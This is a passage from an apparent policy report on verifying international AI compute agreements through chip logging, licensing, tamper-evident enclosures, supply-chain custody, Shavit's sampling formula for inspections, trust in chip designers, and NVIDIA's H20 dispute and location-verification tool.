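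| Function | What the Verifier gains | What it adds to the trusted computing base |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Evidence that an inspector can collect later | The random interrupt, the code that finds and hashes the weights, and the protected storage |
| Reporting | Evidence within hours or days, and a warning when a chip goes silent | The key that signs the reports and the server that receives them |
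| Refusing to run | Control over chips that nobody has declared | The licence check, the counter that measures use, the circuit that slows the chip, and the key that signs licences |

Logging on the chip suits data centres that keep their accelerators off outside networks for security. Reporting needs a connection out of the building. The Verifier doesn't have to trust that connection, because the signature would reveal any alteration, but the Prover can cut it and blame a fault. Shavit's version with a server is meant to collect logs, but it also stops chips from running without a connection. Each chip waits for an acknowledgement before it resumes work, so one that loses its connection stops at its next snapshot.

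Offline licensing deliberately prevents a chip from running without a valid licence. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences that a regulator signs and that expire after a set amount of computing. A licence for 6 × 10²⁰ operations would last an H100 about a week at full speed, and longer if the chip were idle part of the time. Because the limit is on computing rather than time, the chip does not need a trustworthy clock. The licence is a small file, so someone can carry it into a building with no network connection.

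*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme from a RAND report in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. It compares this with Intel On Demand, a commercial service through which customers pay to unlock features of processors they already own. If the Prover hid its 1,000 accelerators in an undeclared building without valid licences, they would do the work of ten, and the 30-day training run would take more than eight years. The licence scheme would slow the run even if nobody collected the chips' logs, whereas logging alone would not.

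If the regulator issues licences based on workload certificates, the false climate simulation still gets a licence. Licensing also creates a new danger because it depends on a secret signing key. Anybody who steals the key can license hidden data centres, and its rightful holder can cripple another country's accelerators by not issuing new licences.

Baker and colleagues propose a version in which the Verifier can observe licensing but cannot block it. A small, known group of the Prover's own chips would issue the licences, and the Verifier would monitor all communication with that group. The Prover could license any chip, including one in a secret building, but the Verifier would know that someone had requested a licence. Sabotaging these few chips would stop all the others, so the Prover would want spares in secure places. A state is much more likely to accept this arrangement than a foreign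 off-switch, although enforcement would again depend on diplomacy.

### How much software the Verifier has to trust

Workload certificates need software on the server's processor as well as on the accelerator, and the amount of software can vary widely. Linux, the operating system on most servers, has millions of lines of code. Baker and colleagues note that people have examined it for decades and still found more than 1,000 security flaws in recent years. An operating system written only for verification could be much smaller, since it would need few drivers and no graphical interface.

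The Verifier might not need to trust the Prover's operating system, because a hypervisor, the program that creates virtual machines and keeps them apart, can confine a compromised one. Baker and colleagues report that some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines of code exposed to attack. A security expert they interviewed thought that one of these, KVM, would be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. That may be too optimistic, since KVM is part of the Linux kernel and normally depends on the rest of that much larger program.

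The seL4 kernel is smaller still. It had about 8,700 lines of C code in 2009, when its developers published a proof that the code meets its specification. The proof assumed that the compiler, some hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct. It covered only the kernel, so the driver that controls an accelerator would need separate verification.

A small hypervisor can read all of a virtual machine's memory, but it cannot distinguish a weight from a temperature. Interpreting the memory, recognising gradient descent and testing declarations require more code, which may be far larger than the hypervisor. If that code runs on the Prover's machines, the Verifier has to protect it against an expert attacker with full access to the building.

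This favours logging on the chip and analysing the logs later. Taking a snapshot requires little more than an interrupt, a copy and a hash. The complicated analysis can run on the trusted cluster, where the Verifier can improve or correct it without updating millions of chips. The drawback is that the Verifier may discover a forbidden model only after somebody has trained and copied it.

### How close these mechanisms are to use

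*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-level scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products, and "near-term" ones need only further engineering. "Requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear plan for building it. The ratings below are the most relevant to monitoring software.

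| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying jobs from their activity | Currently deployable with cooperative users, near-term against evasion | No systematic tests against deliberate evasion |
| Measuring a site's electricity use | Currently deployable for rough detection | Cannot tell training from other heavy computing |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | Existing counters are for debugging and do not resist tampering |
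| Attesting to a job with Confidential Computing | Requires R&D | Training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips |
| Proof of training, including weight snapshots | Requires R&D | No protocol that is both efficient and provably secure |
| Licences that the hardware enforces | Requires R&D | Vulnerable to an owner who can tamper with the chip |
| Slowing or disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D, politically speculative | States will not want others to control their chips |

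Ansari based the ratings on a personal reading of the published literature, without an expert panel or independent tests. "Near-term" seems optimistic for classification that resists evasion, because nobody has systematically measured how well it does so. The entry on Confidential Computing is partly out of date. Ansari writes that the technology does not yet support jobs on several GPUs, but servers with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs do support them. The rating still seems right, because attesting to one server's firmware falls far short of showing what thousands of chips are computing together.

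Simpler versions already exist for parties that cooperate. Baker and colleagues mention a limited workload certificate released as open-source software in 2023. They also describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, used Confidential Computing to run safety evaluations without revealing confidential material. Neither had to withstand an owner trying to produce a false record. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that count their own operations, and that it would take another four years for enough of these chips to be in use.

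## Physical tampering, custody and inspection by sampling

The monitoring software would run on machines in the Prover's own building, so even if it were flawless, the Prover could open a server, cut a connection, or move an accelerator to a site that inspectors don't know about. The seventh premise, that no chip is missing or altered, therefore depends on physical inspections and on records of where each chip has been since the foundry made it.

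### Why an owner is harder to stop than a hacker

A remote attacker can only send data through the connections that the designer left open, and a failed attempt may show up in someone else's records. A chip's owner can drop its supply voltage at a critical moment, attach a probe to the circuit board or grind away the package, and can keep trying every day for a year unobserved. The security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) announced a talk on how this problem affects the mechanisms proposed for AI chips. According to the abstract, someone with enough time can image or modify a chip and extract its secrets, even while it runs.

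Physical attacks are harder for the Prover to scale than firmware attacks. A firmware flaw may work on every chip of the same type, but a Prover that wants to stop 15,000 accelerators from reporting by altering their circuits has to open and alter each one. Every altered accelerator also gives an inspector another chance to notice the tampering.

### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021) distinguishes four functions of protective measures. Tamper evidence means that an intruder leaves marks, for example on a seal or coating that deforms permanently. Tamper resistance makes intrusion slow and expensive, as a bank safe does. Tamper detection uses sensors to notice an intrusion as it happens, and a tamper response then acts, for example by wiping the keys or destroying the device. A tamper-proof enclosure, in the sense used here, usually combines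 a strong case with sensors and a response.

A tamper-evident chip is useful only if the Verifier inspects it in person, because otherwise the Prover can break the seal without being detected. The inspector has to get into the building, examine the right chip and know what an undamaged seal looks like.

A tamper-proof enclosure works between visits, but the Verifier has to trust much more equipment. The sensors must cover every way in, the battery must last, and the response must finish before the attacker can stop it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one arrangement in which the enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. An honest Prover would then lose an expensive accelerator whenever a sensor gave a false alarm. Erasing only the device key would be cheaper. The accelerator could still compute but could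 no longer sign its logs, so the Verifier would know to inspect it.

### From the wafer to the data centre

An accelerator passes through several companies before its owner switches it on. It could go missing at any of them, or somebody could swap it for another.

| Step | What could go wrong | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The foundry makes extra wafers and sends them to an undeclared buyer | A count of wafers started and finished, checked against video of the main machines |
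| Dicing and testing | Somebody writes off good dies as faulty and keeps them | Test results for each die, and witnessed destruction of the rejects |
| Packaging | A worker mounts a different die or sets a good one aside | A count of dies received, packages shipped and rejects, with each serial number tied to a position on a wafer |
| Server assembly | Somebody diverts an accelerator or adds a hidden device to the board | A list of the accelerators in each server, photographs of the board and a seal on the case |
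| Data centre | The owner moves or resells an accelerator, or reports it broken | A register of owners and locations, spot checks, and the remains of broken chips |

Shavit proposes starting this record at the foundries because there are so few of them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make chips at 14 nm or more advanced process nodes. Other countries could detect a new facility by tracking the machines it would need to buy. The plants that cut up and package the wafers are less concentrated, so the wafers and dies need secure transport between them. If any go missing, the last company that held them is responsible. Each finished chip then gets an entry in the directory of owners, which the consortium updates when somebody resells or damages the chip.

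Holding the last company with custody responsible for missing chips should deter ordinary theft. It would deter a state much less, since the state could arrange for one of its own packaging companies to lose the chips and take the blame.

A plant could probably hide chips most easily by reporting good dies as faulty. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of an H100. In a hypothetical run of 25,000 wafers, if 20 dies on each wafer were faulty but the plant reported 25, it would ship 875,000 good dies and keep another 125,000 that appear in no register. Inspectors would therefore have to count rejected dies as carefully as shipped ones, and watch the rejects being destroyed.

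Accurate delivery records can also fail to reveal an attack. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden and cited by Staat and colleagues, the US National Security Agency could apparently intercept equipment in transit and install a backdoor that the recipient had almost no chance of detecting. The sender's and recipient's paperwork would still agree, so the recipient would need to compare the equipment itself with photographs or measurements taken before it left.

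*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sets out rules that such a register might be used to enforce. States would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and declare the machines used to make the chips. Data-centre chips would be allowed only in production plants, data centres, storage sites and destruction facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. A chip that stayed in transit too long would therefore count as missing, even if its paperwork was complete.

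Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips inside the data centre and install cameras to confirm that none leave. This could start as soon as inspectors have access to the buildings. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes tamper-evident cameras whose footage third parties could view, and door controls that they could check. The Verifier might accept such cameras for counting servers, but a camera in the aisle would not show what a technician did inside a server.

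### What an inspector does with a chip

Shavit describes two ways to inspect a chip the Verifier has chosen at random. The inspector can go to the data centre, which is cheaper if several of the chosen chips are there. Or the Prover can take out the server containing the chip, remove its storage drives and other sensitive parts, and send it to a neutral site. A Prover worried about spies would probably prefer the second option, since no foreign inspector would enter the building.

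The inspection itself has three parts.

1. The inspector compares the chip's serial number with the one requested. This confirms that the Prover still has that chip and has not secretly resold it.
2. The inspector reads the hashes of the weight snapshots from the chip, to compare them with the training transcripts that the Prover has submitted.
3. The inspector checks that nobody has physically tampered with the logging mechanism or with the circuits that check the firmware.

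A chip's serial number is often burned into it and can be read both on its surface and electronically. Neither reading is conclusive, because a forger can print a number on a package and altered firmware can report a false one. The inspector should also have the chip sign a fresh random number with its registered device key.

If transport delays the handover until a week after the Verifier's request, the Prover's technicians may be able to restore an altered chip to its original state. The Verifier could reduce this risk by sending somebody to seal the chip's server within hours of choosing it. A Prover would gain little by refusing, since Shavit treats refusal as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

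### The inspection formula

To work out how many chips to inspect, Shavit derives the formula

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ / T).

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the probability of catching the run that the Verifier wants to reach.
- H is the size of the training run, in operations.
- a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day.
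- T is the length of the run, in days.
- C is the number of chips the Prover owns.
- f is the average number of weight snapshots that a chip takes per day.
- Tₘ is the length of a monitoring period, in days. The Verifier wants to catch the run within this time after it ends.

One chip can do aT operations during the run, so the Prover needs at least H/(aT) chips. Dividing by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ) is the chance that a chip in the run has taken at least one snapshot in a monitoring period. Multiplying the two gives the chance that one inspection exposes the run, and the logarithms convert this into the number of inspections needed. The last factor spreads the inspections over the monitoring periods.

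One of Shavit's examples is a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations by a Prover with 100,000 H100s. Each chip does 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations a day and takes a snapshot every ten days on average, and p is 90%. The paper's caption gives T as 30 days, but the published result comes out only if the run lasts 365 days and the monitoring period is 30. The run then needs

9.9 × 10²⁴ / (8.64 × 10¹⁹ × 365) ≈ 314 chips,

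or 0.314% of the stock. About 95% of them would have a snapshot, so each inspection has a 0.2983% chance of exposing the run. Over a year, the Verifier needs

ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.002983) ≈ 771 inspections,

or about 64 in each 30-day period.

The same arithmetic applies to a larger case not in Shavit's paper. Suppose the run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the Prover owns a million H100-class chips. The run needs about 15,855 of them, or 1.59% of the stock, and the Verifier needs about 152 inspections a year. The number of inspections falls because the run occupies a larger share of the chips.

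Both results assume that the chips work at full theoretical speed all year. Real chips are slower, so the Prover would need more of them and would be easier to catch. A more awkward limitation is that the formula guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H operations. Snapshots from the first H operations show nothing forbidden, because the Prover could have stopped there. To catch runs of H operations, a Verifier has to use H/2 in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

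Shavit checked whether the Prover could better avoid detection by changing the schedule. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the probability of detection, and using fewer chips for longer lowers it by less than 5%, because each of those chips goes through more rounds of inspection.

Companies are harder to catch if they collude. If ten companies each contribute a few chips to one run, the Verifier may find nothing by auditing any one of them, so it has to treat all their chips as a single stock. For ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

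An inspector who examines 1,000 chips a year has about two hours for each. That is enough time to read the serial number and the log and to look closely at a seal, but not to X-ray the chip or open its package, so the check for physical tampering would have to be quick.

### When the altered chips keep no log

A Prover that can tamper with its chips would not leave snapshots for inspectors to find. Suppose that it has altered every chip in the forbidden run so that none of them logs anything. The snapshot term in the formula then has to give way to q, the probability that an inspection of an altered chip notices the alteration. The number of inspections in a year becomes

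ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × H / (aTC)).

The results below are again arithmetic, for the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations and a million chips.

| What exposes the run | Inspections a year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|
| A snapshot on an unaltered chip | About 152 |
| Tampering that inspectors notice half the time (q = 0.5) | About 289 |
| Tampering that they notice one time in 100 (q = 0.01) | About 14,500 |
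| Tampering that they never notice (q = 0) | No number is enough |

Even at q = 0.01, about 15 inspectors could do the work, so a Verifier can cope with unreliable inspections as long as the misses are random. False alarms might be a bigger problem than the workload. If inspectors mistook harmless scratches for tampering on 1% of untampered chips, 14,500 inspections would produce about 145 false alarms a year.

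These figures also hold only if the chips stay altered until somebody inspects them. If an attack leaves no mark, or the Prover can undo it before the inspection, q is zero. The 2025 attack on server processors comes close to this, because the researchers tapped the connection between the processor and its memory without opening the processor. A Prover could remove the tapping equipment before inspectors arrived. Accelerators are harder to attack this way because their main memory is inside the package.

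Shavit is fairly optimistic about q, arguing that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. However, the paper gives no figure for q.

### Tests of enclosures and sensors

Commercial security modules, which banks and cloud companies use to store keys, show that tamper-proofing can work for small devices. Under the American standard FIPS 140, modules at the third of four security levels must detect physical attacks and erase their secrets. Amazon's module for its key service meets this level with a hard metal case and a switch that reacts when somebody removes the cover. IBM's 4767, a plug-in card certified at the fourth level, has voltage and temperature sensors and a mesh of conductors around its electronics. Staat and colleagues report that an analysis of an earlier IBM card found good protection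 against physical attack.

A mesh like IBM's is expensive to manufacture, hard to extend to a whole server, and impossible to reseal once opened, which is a problem for machines that need repairs. Staat and colleagues therefore tried radio waves. Antennas inside a metal case send and receive a signal, and anything that enters the case changes the reflections. The system raises an alarm when the signal differs too much from a stored reference. After a repair, the operator can record a new reference.

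To test the idea, the researchers drilled a grid of holes in the lids of two cases and had a robot lower metal needles through them. In an empty aluminium box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm deep. The other case was a working Dell server, 90 mm high, where fans and temperature changes also disturbed the signal. Over ten days, the system reliably detected needles 1 mm thick at a depth of 40 mm, but a thinner or shallower needle might have gone unnoticed. Some parts of a complicated case may also receive too little signal, so the designer has to add antennas or accept the gap.

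This result is encouraging for a device that could fit into existing servers, but a treaty would require much more. The sensor would have to work for years in servers full of 700-watt accelerators that produce far more heat than the one in the test. It also needs a battery, and the Prover controls the power. The researchers say that any loss of power must count as a loss of integrity, because somebody could have tampered with the sensor in the meantime. With eight accelerators in each server, a million accelerators would fill 125,000 servers, and one false alarm per server per year would mean about 340 every day. A Verifier that received so many might start to ignore them, which would help a dishonest Prover.

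Enclosures made specifically for AI servers are at an earlier stage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design for a monitoring processor inside a secure enclosure, lists a tamper-evident enclosure as the first of its future projects. Baker and colleagues include tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that still have to be designed and manufactured. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites newer work by Happel on tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators. The paper's design records the traffic on cables leaving a cluster and needs no processor that both sides trust. But it assumes that somebody is physically monitoring the building for hidden connections, and the paper does not try to solve that problem.

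The needle test measured how well a sensor detects one kind of intrusion, not how often an inspector spots an altered accelerator. To estimate q, one team could alter some accelerators in a large batch using its best methods, and another could try to find them, with two hours to inspect each accelerator. Until a Verifier has such a result for its own seals and inspectors, it should assume q is low and choose chips on which tampering is hard to reverse.

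### Chips that no inspector can select

The formula covers only the chips in the register. In the larger example, 15,855 unlisted H100s would be enough for the whole run, and the Verifier could inspect every listed chip without finding anything. The register would have to include more than 98.4% of the Prover's chips just to rule this out, which is unrealistic while so many chips have no known owner.

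Many of these chips were on sale before anyone planned such a scheme. Shavit acknowledges that older chips may lack the necessary security features, and that governments may be unable to upgrade or even find them. Together, these older chips set a minimum size for the training runs that the system can detect. He expects them to matter less as newer chips become faster, but this will take a while. An A100, the model before the H100, is about 31% as fast, so about 51,000 A100s could do the same run in a year.

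There are a few options for old chips that the Verifier can find. Shavit suggests permanently attaching each chip to a server processor that has the missing security features and can manage the logging, although the attachment would also need protection. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version of a monitoring processor with a secure enclosure could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. The Prover could also destroy the old chips under observation and buy new ones.

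Small sites make the missing chips harder to find. The 2025 draft treaty would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be registered. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulator to estimate that clusters below this limit, linked by ordinary internet connections, could together carry out a training run of 10²⁵ operations with about $31 million of hardware. The simulator extrapolates from much smaller experiments, so the price is uncertain, but the general conclusion does not depend on it.

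Older chips are well suited to this. The A100, for example, is cheap and plentiful, and has a lot of memory for its speed. Fifty A100s count as slightly less than 16 H100s under the draft treaty's definition but have more than three times as much memory, so they can hold a larger model. Rahman proposes a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory per unregistered cluster, which would raise the cost of the run by roughly half.

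A register would still help against such a network, because training over slow connections wastes computing power and so needs more chips. But recent methods allow a training run to mix different types of chip, so the Prover could add old, unregistered accelerators to newer ones that the Verifier is tracking. Location reports would not solve this problem, because many of the old chips cannot produce them.

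Hundreds of small sites need many technicians, any of whom could inform the Verifier. Rahman also recommends challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at short notice. The United States and Russia carried out 18 a year at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. Evidence from one discovered site could lead inspectors to the others. But some newer training methods still work when sites drop out, so inspectors would need to visit all the suspected sites at the same time.

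## What still depends on trusting the designer

The chip's designer would supply an inspector entering a data centre today with a list of genuine device certificates, a list of approved firmware hashes and a figure for how fast each accelerator can run. If the designer is helping the Prover cheat, the inspector is only checking the designer's claims against each other.

### Where the Verifier takes the designer's word

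In the opening calculation, a dishonest designer breaks four of the seven premises. In current practice, the Verifier also needs information from the designer for the other three.

| Premise | What the designer supplies | How a dishonest designer could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The design has no hidden function | The design files, if it shows them to anyone | Add a circuit that stops the logging on a signal |
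| The silicon matches the design | The layout that inspectors compare with the chip | Hand over a layout that already contains the Trojan |
| The device key is unique and secret | The certificate for each key | Keep copies of keys, or certify chips that do not exist |
| Only signed firmware runs | The signatures and the version numbers | Sign a version without logging for one customer |
| The firmware does what its signer claims, and it ran throughout | The reference values | List the hash of bad firmware as approved |
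| The firmware sees the real workload | A description of the memory system, and the chip's stated speed | Leave out a region of memory, or understate the speed |
| No chip is missing or altered | Sales records and, lately, a tool that reports location | Leave some chips out of the records |

A false figure for speed sounds like a minor problem, but it would undermine compute accounting, which compares the work on a chip's certificates with the work the chip could have done. Suppose the designer states a speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and the real speed is a quarter higher. A Prover with 10,000 of these chips could account for all of their stated capacity and still have

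10,000 × 0.25 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 × 30 ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations

left over in 30 days. That is two and a half times the training run that the Prover disguised as a climate simulation in the earlier example.

Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to check the figure. The Verifier can compare the new chip with chips whose speed it knows, which gives an approximate answer. Or it can delayer a chip, work out from the circuits how many operations the chip does in each clock cycle, and measure the clock speed separately, for example from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. A chip with 500 arithmetic units that each do 1,000 operations per cycle, at 2 billion cycles per second, can do

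500 × 1,000 × 2 × 10⁹ = 10¹⁵ operations per second.

Designers often build in spare units and switch off the faulty ones, so counting units under a microscope may overstate how many work. The Verifier would then need to know which units are off and whether anybody could switch them back on.

### Why a dishonest designer is harder to catch than a dishonest foundry

Puschner's blue team found 37 of 40 planted changes because it could compare each chip with a layout file. If the designer had made the changes before handing over the file, the chip and the file would have matched, and even a perfect inspection would have found nothing.

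To catch a dishonest foundry, the Verifier has to check whether the chip matches the honest design. If the designer is dishonest, there is no honest design to compare against, so the Verifier has to judge whether the design itself is harmless. This is much harder, partly because the Verifier must first decide everything the chip should not do.

A larger sample does not help either. A backdoor in the design is in every chip, so reviewers who cannot recognise it in one will not recognise it in the others.

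The foundry also loses its chance to tamper with the chips once the wafers ship, while the designer keeps signing firmware, issuing certificates and publishing reference values for as long as the chips are in use. The designer could sell a sound chip and start acting dishonestly three years later on its government's orders. A review the Verifier completed before the purchase would not cover this.

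Baker and colleagues name four extra problems that an untrusted designer creates: control of the keys, backdoors in the design, false reference values and false performance figures. They think these may be resolvable, and for the reference values they suggest that the Verifier and the Prover simulate a compliant start-up together and record the hashes it produces. This would replace the designer's list, but the two sides would still need a computer that both trust, and the Verifier would need a reason to believe that the firmware is compliant.

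### The argument that some trust always remains

A sceptic could argue that no amount of checking removes the need to trust the designer:

1. No test of a complex chip covers everything the chip can do.
2. A hidden function can wait for a trigger that only the designer knows.
3. The designer knows the design better than any reviewer.
4. So anyone who relies on the chip's reports is trusting the designer to some extent.

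Flaws found in products whose designers wanted them to be secure support the claim about testing. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and root-of-trust technologies. They also mention that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a highly certified security component. If reviewers miss this many accidental flaws, they would presumably miss some deliberate ones.

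However, the claim is about complex chips. A formal proof can cover every possible input to a small block, as one did for the CHERIoT-Ibex processor. The Verifier can then take less of the chip on trust, if the proof's assumptions hold and the small block really controls the rest of the chip.

The secret trigger is a serious problem even for a reviewer who has the complete design. Suppose a circuit hashes every 256-bit number it receives and compares the result with a stored value. A reviewer who found the circuit could read the stored value but could not work out which number sets it off. The circuit itself would still be suspicious, because a designer would struggle to explain why an accelerator's memory system needs it.

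The designer of a security processor would not have to explain a circuit that responds to a secret input, because checking for secrets that only one party can produce is the processor's job. The firmware signing key is already such a trigger, since its holder can change what the chip does at any time without a hidden circuit. Even years of searching for Trojans would gain the Verifier little if the designer kept sole control of that key.

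A trigger also has to reach the chip. If the Prover and the designer work together, the Prover can feed the trigger in with the training data. An operator that distrusts the designer can keep its machines off outside networks. This would block a signal from abroad but not a timer inside the chip.

The designer's better knowledge of the chip helps it mainly at the start, when it can test a backdoor against every published detection tool before selling any chips. Nobody can change the circuits afterwards, so a chip in the Verifier's storeroom remains evidence for decades. A backdoor planted in 2026 would have to escape the inspection tools of 2036, and an engineer who knows about it might talk before then. But by 2036 the forbidden model would have been trained long ago, and a flaw that takes one or two lines of code may be known to only one engineer, so a leak is less likely.

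The argument works for a whole data-centre GPU, but it shows only that the probability of a hidden function is above zero, not how large it is. One could make the same argument about the Verifier's own microscopes and computers, and few people would conclude that the Verifier should not use them.

### Would a designer risk its market?

A Verifier may be able to tolerate some doubt about whether a chip contains a backdoor if the designer has too much to lose by cheating. A company that sells accelerators around the world would lose many customers if somebody proved that it had planted a backdoor, so even a modest chance of discovery might deter it.

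The strength of this reply depends on how customers treat honest designers too. Let L be the value of the market at risk and G the value of the backdoor to the designer. Let c be the chance that the designer loses the market if it cheats, and h the chance that it loses the market even if it is honest. Cheating does not pay if

(c − h) × L > G.

The threat of losing customers gives a designer little reason to stay honest if customers punish suspicion as heavily as guilt. Suppose the market is worth $100 billion and a cheating designer has a 30% chance of losing it. If an honest designer has a 1% chance, the deterrent is worth $29 billion. If customers also leave because of rumours, raising the honest designer's chance to 25%, the deterrent is worth only $5 billion.

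Discovery of a backdoor may also harm the chip's designer less than the argument assumes, because a well-made backdoor looks like a mistake and chip companies survive mistakes. NVIDIA and AMD still sell processors in large numbers despite the flaws in the Tegra X1's boot ROM and in AMD's microcode check.

Few people are paid enough to look for hardware flaws. Baker and colleagues found that companies with reward programmes rarely offer outsiders more than $100,000, even for critical hardware vulnerabilities. A government that wanted to keep a backdoor secret could easily pay more.

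The largest gap in the argument is that the designer's government might value a secret training run far more than the designer's foreign sales. It could compensate the designer for its losses or order it to cooperate. Deterring the designer would then achieve little unless something also deterred the government.

### China's questions about the H20

China's dispute with NVIDIA over the H20 AI chip is a real case of a state suspecting a foreign designer. NVIDIA designed the chip for the Chinese market and made it less powerful than its best products because of American export controls.

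On 21 July 2025, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips during design and activate them with specific signals. Ten days later, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA and required it to explain the risk of vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 and submit supporting documents.

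The regulator's statement mentioned American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. It did not describe any suspicious circuit or test of an H20.

NVIDIA replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. In August it published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which was also aimed at Washington. It argued that built-in controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

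The post's main historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and NVIDIA argues that the government's access by itself also undermined users' confidence.

Neither the accusation nor the denial should change a Verifier's opinion much. The rule for updating on a statement is

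odds of a backdoor afterwards = odds before × P(statement if there is a backdoor) / P(statement if there is none).

A designer would deny having a backdoor whether or not it had one, so the last fraction is close to 1. The accusation is only slightly more informative, because a regulator that had found a backdoor would probably object to the chip, but so might one that wanted companies to buy Chinese chips instead.

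NVIDIA's denial could also be completely true and still leave a Chinese operator exposed, because the company can sign new firmware without any backdoor.

The dispute still hurt sales. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government and national security work, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

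At the time of the summons, NVIDIA faced only the threat of a Chinese cybersecurity review. The American memory-chip maker Micron had failed such a review in 2023, after less than two months, and Geopolitechs reports that some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products.

In December 2025, President Trump allowed NVIDIA to sell China the more powerful H200. Nearly a year later, NVIDIA was selling only small amounts there and Beijing was slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff. That detour gives a buyer who worries about tampering in transit another reason for suspicion. NVIDIA has since stopped selling the licensed H200s.

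Yet some of the most security-conscious Chinese buyers still wanted NVIDIA's products. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) compared NVIDIA's partner directory with Chinese procurement records and found that at least 23 listed partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations that the United States had blacklisted for military ties. The records do not show that every deal included NVIDIA products, but some tenders specified NVIDIA chips or equivalents.

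This is mixed evidence for the deterrence argument. NVIDIA lost sales in China without anybody publishing proof of a backdoor, so the threat to its market is real but depends little on whether it installed one. Customers who badly needed the chips were willing to overlook the warnings, which weakens the threat. It is also hard to tell how much of the loss came from security fears, because China was promoting its own chip industry and the United States kept changing what NVIDIA could sell.

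### A location check that the designer supplies

NVIDIA was developing a way to locate its chips openly while denying that they could be tracked in secret. In December 2025, TRT World reported that the company had privately demonstrated software that customers could choose to install. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, uses the Confidential Computing features of NVIDIA's GPUs and measures how long messages take to travel between a GPU and NVIDIA-run servers.

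The principle is simple. No message travels faster than light, so a quick reply means that the chip must be nearby:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most

300,000 km/s × 0.002 s / 2 = 300 km

away. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so no reply from there could arrive in less than about 13 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply and make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer unless some device near the server answers with the chip's key. The check is therefore only as good as the protection of the device key.

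Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of NVIDIA's location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius covers more than 3,000 square kilometres. This accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but a treaty inspector looking for a particular building would need a more precise location.

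Fleet Intelligence became less voluntary in November 2026. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join if they wanted to become official NVIDIA partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for all neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States, but it gave no start date.

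NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimated worldwide, a total that includes other companies' chips.

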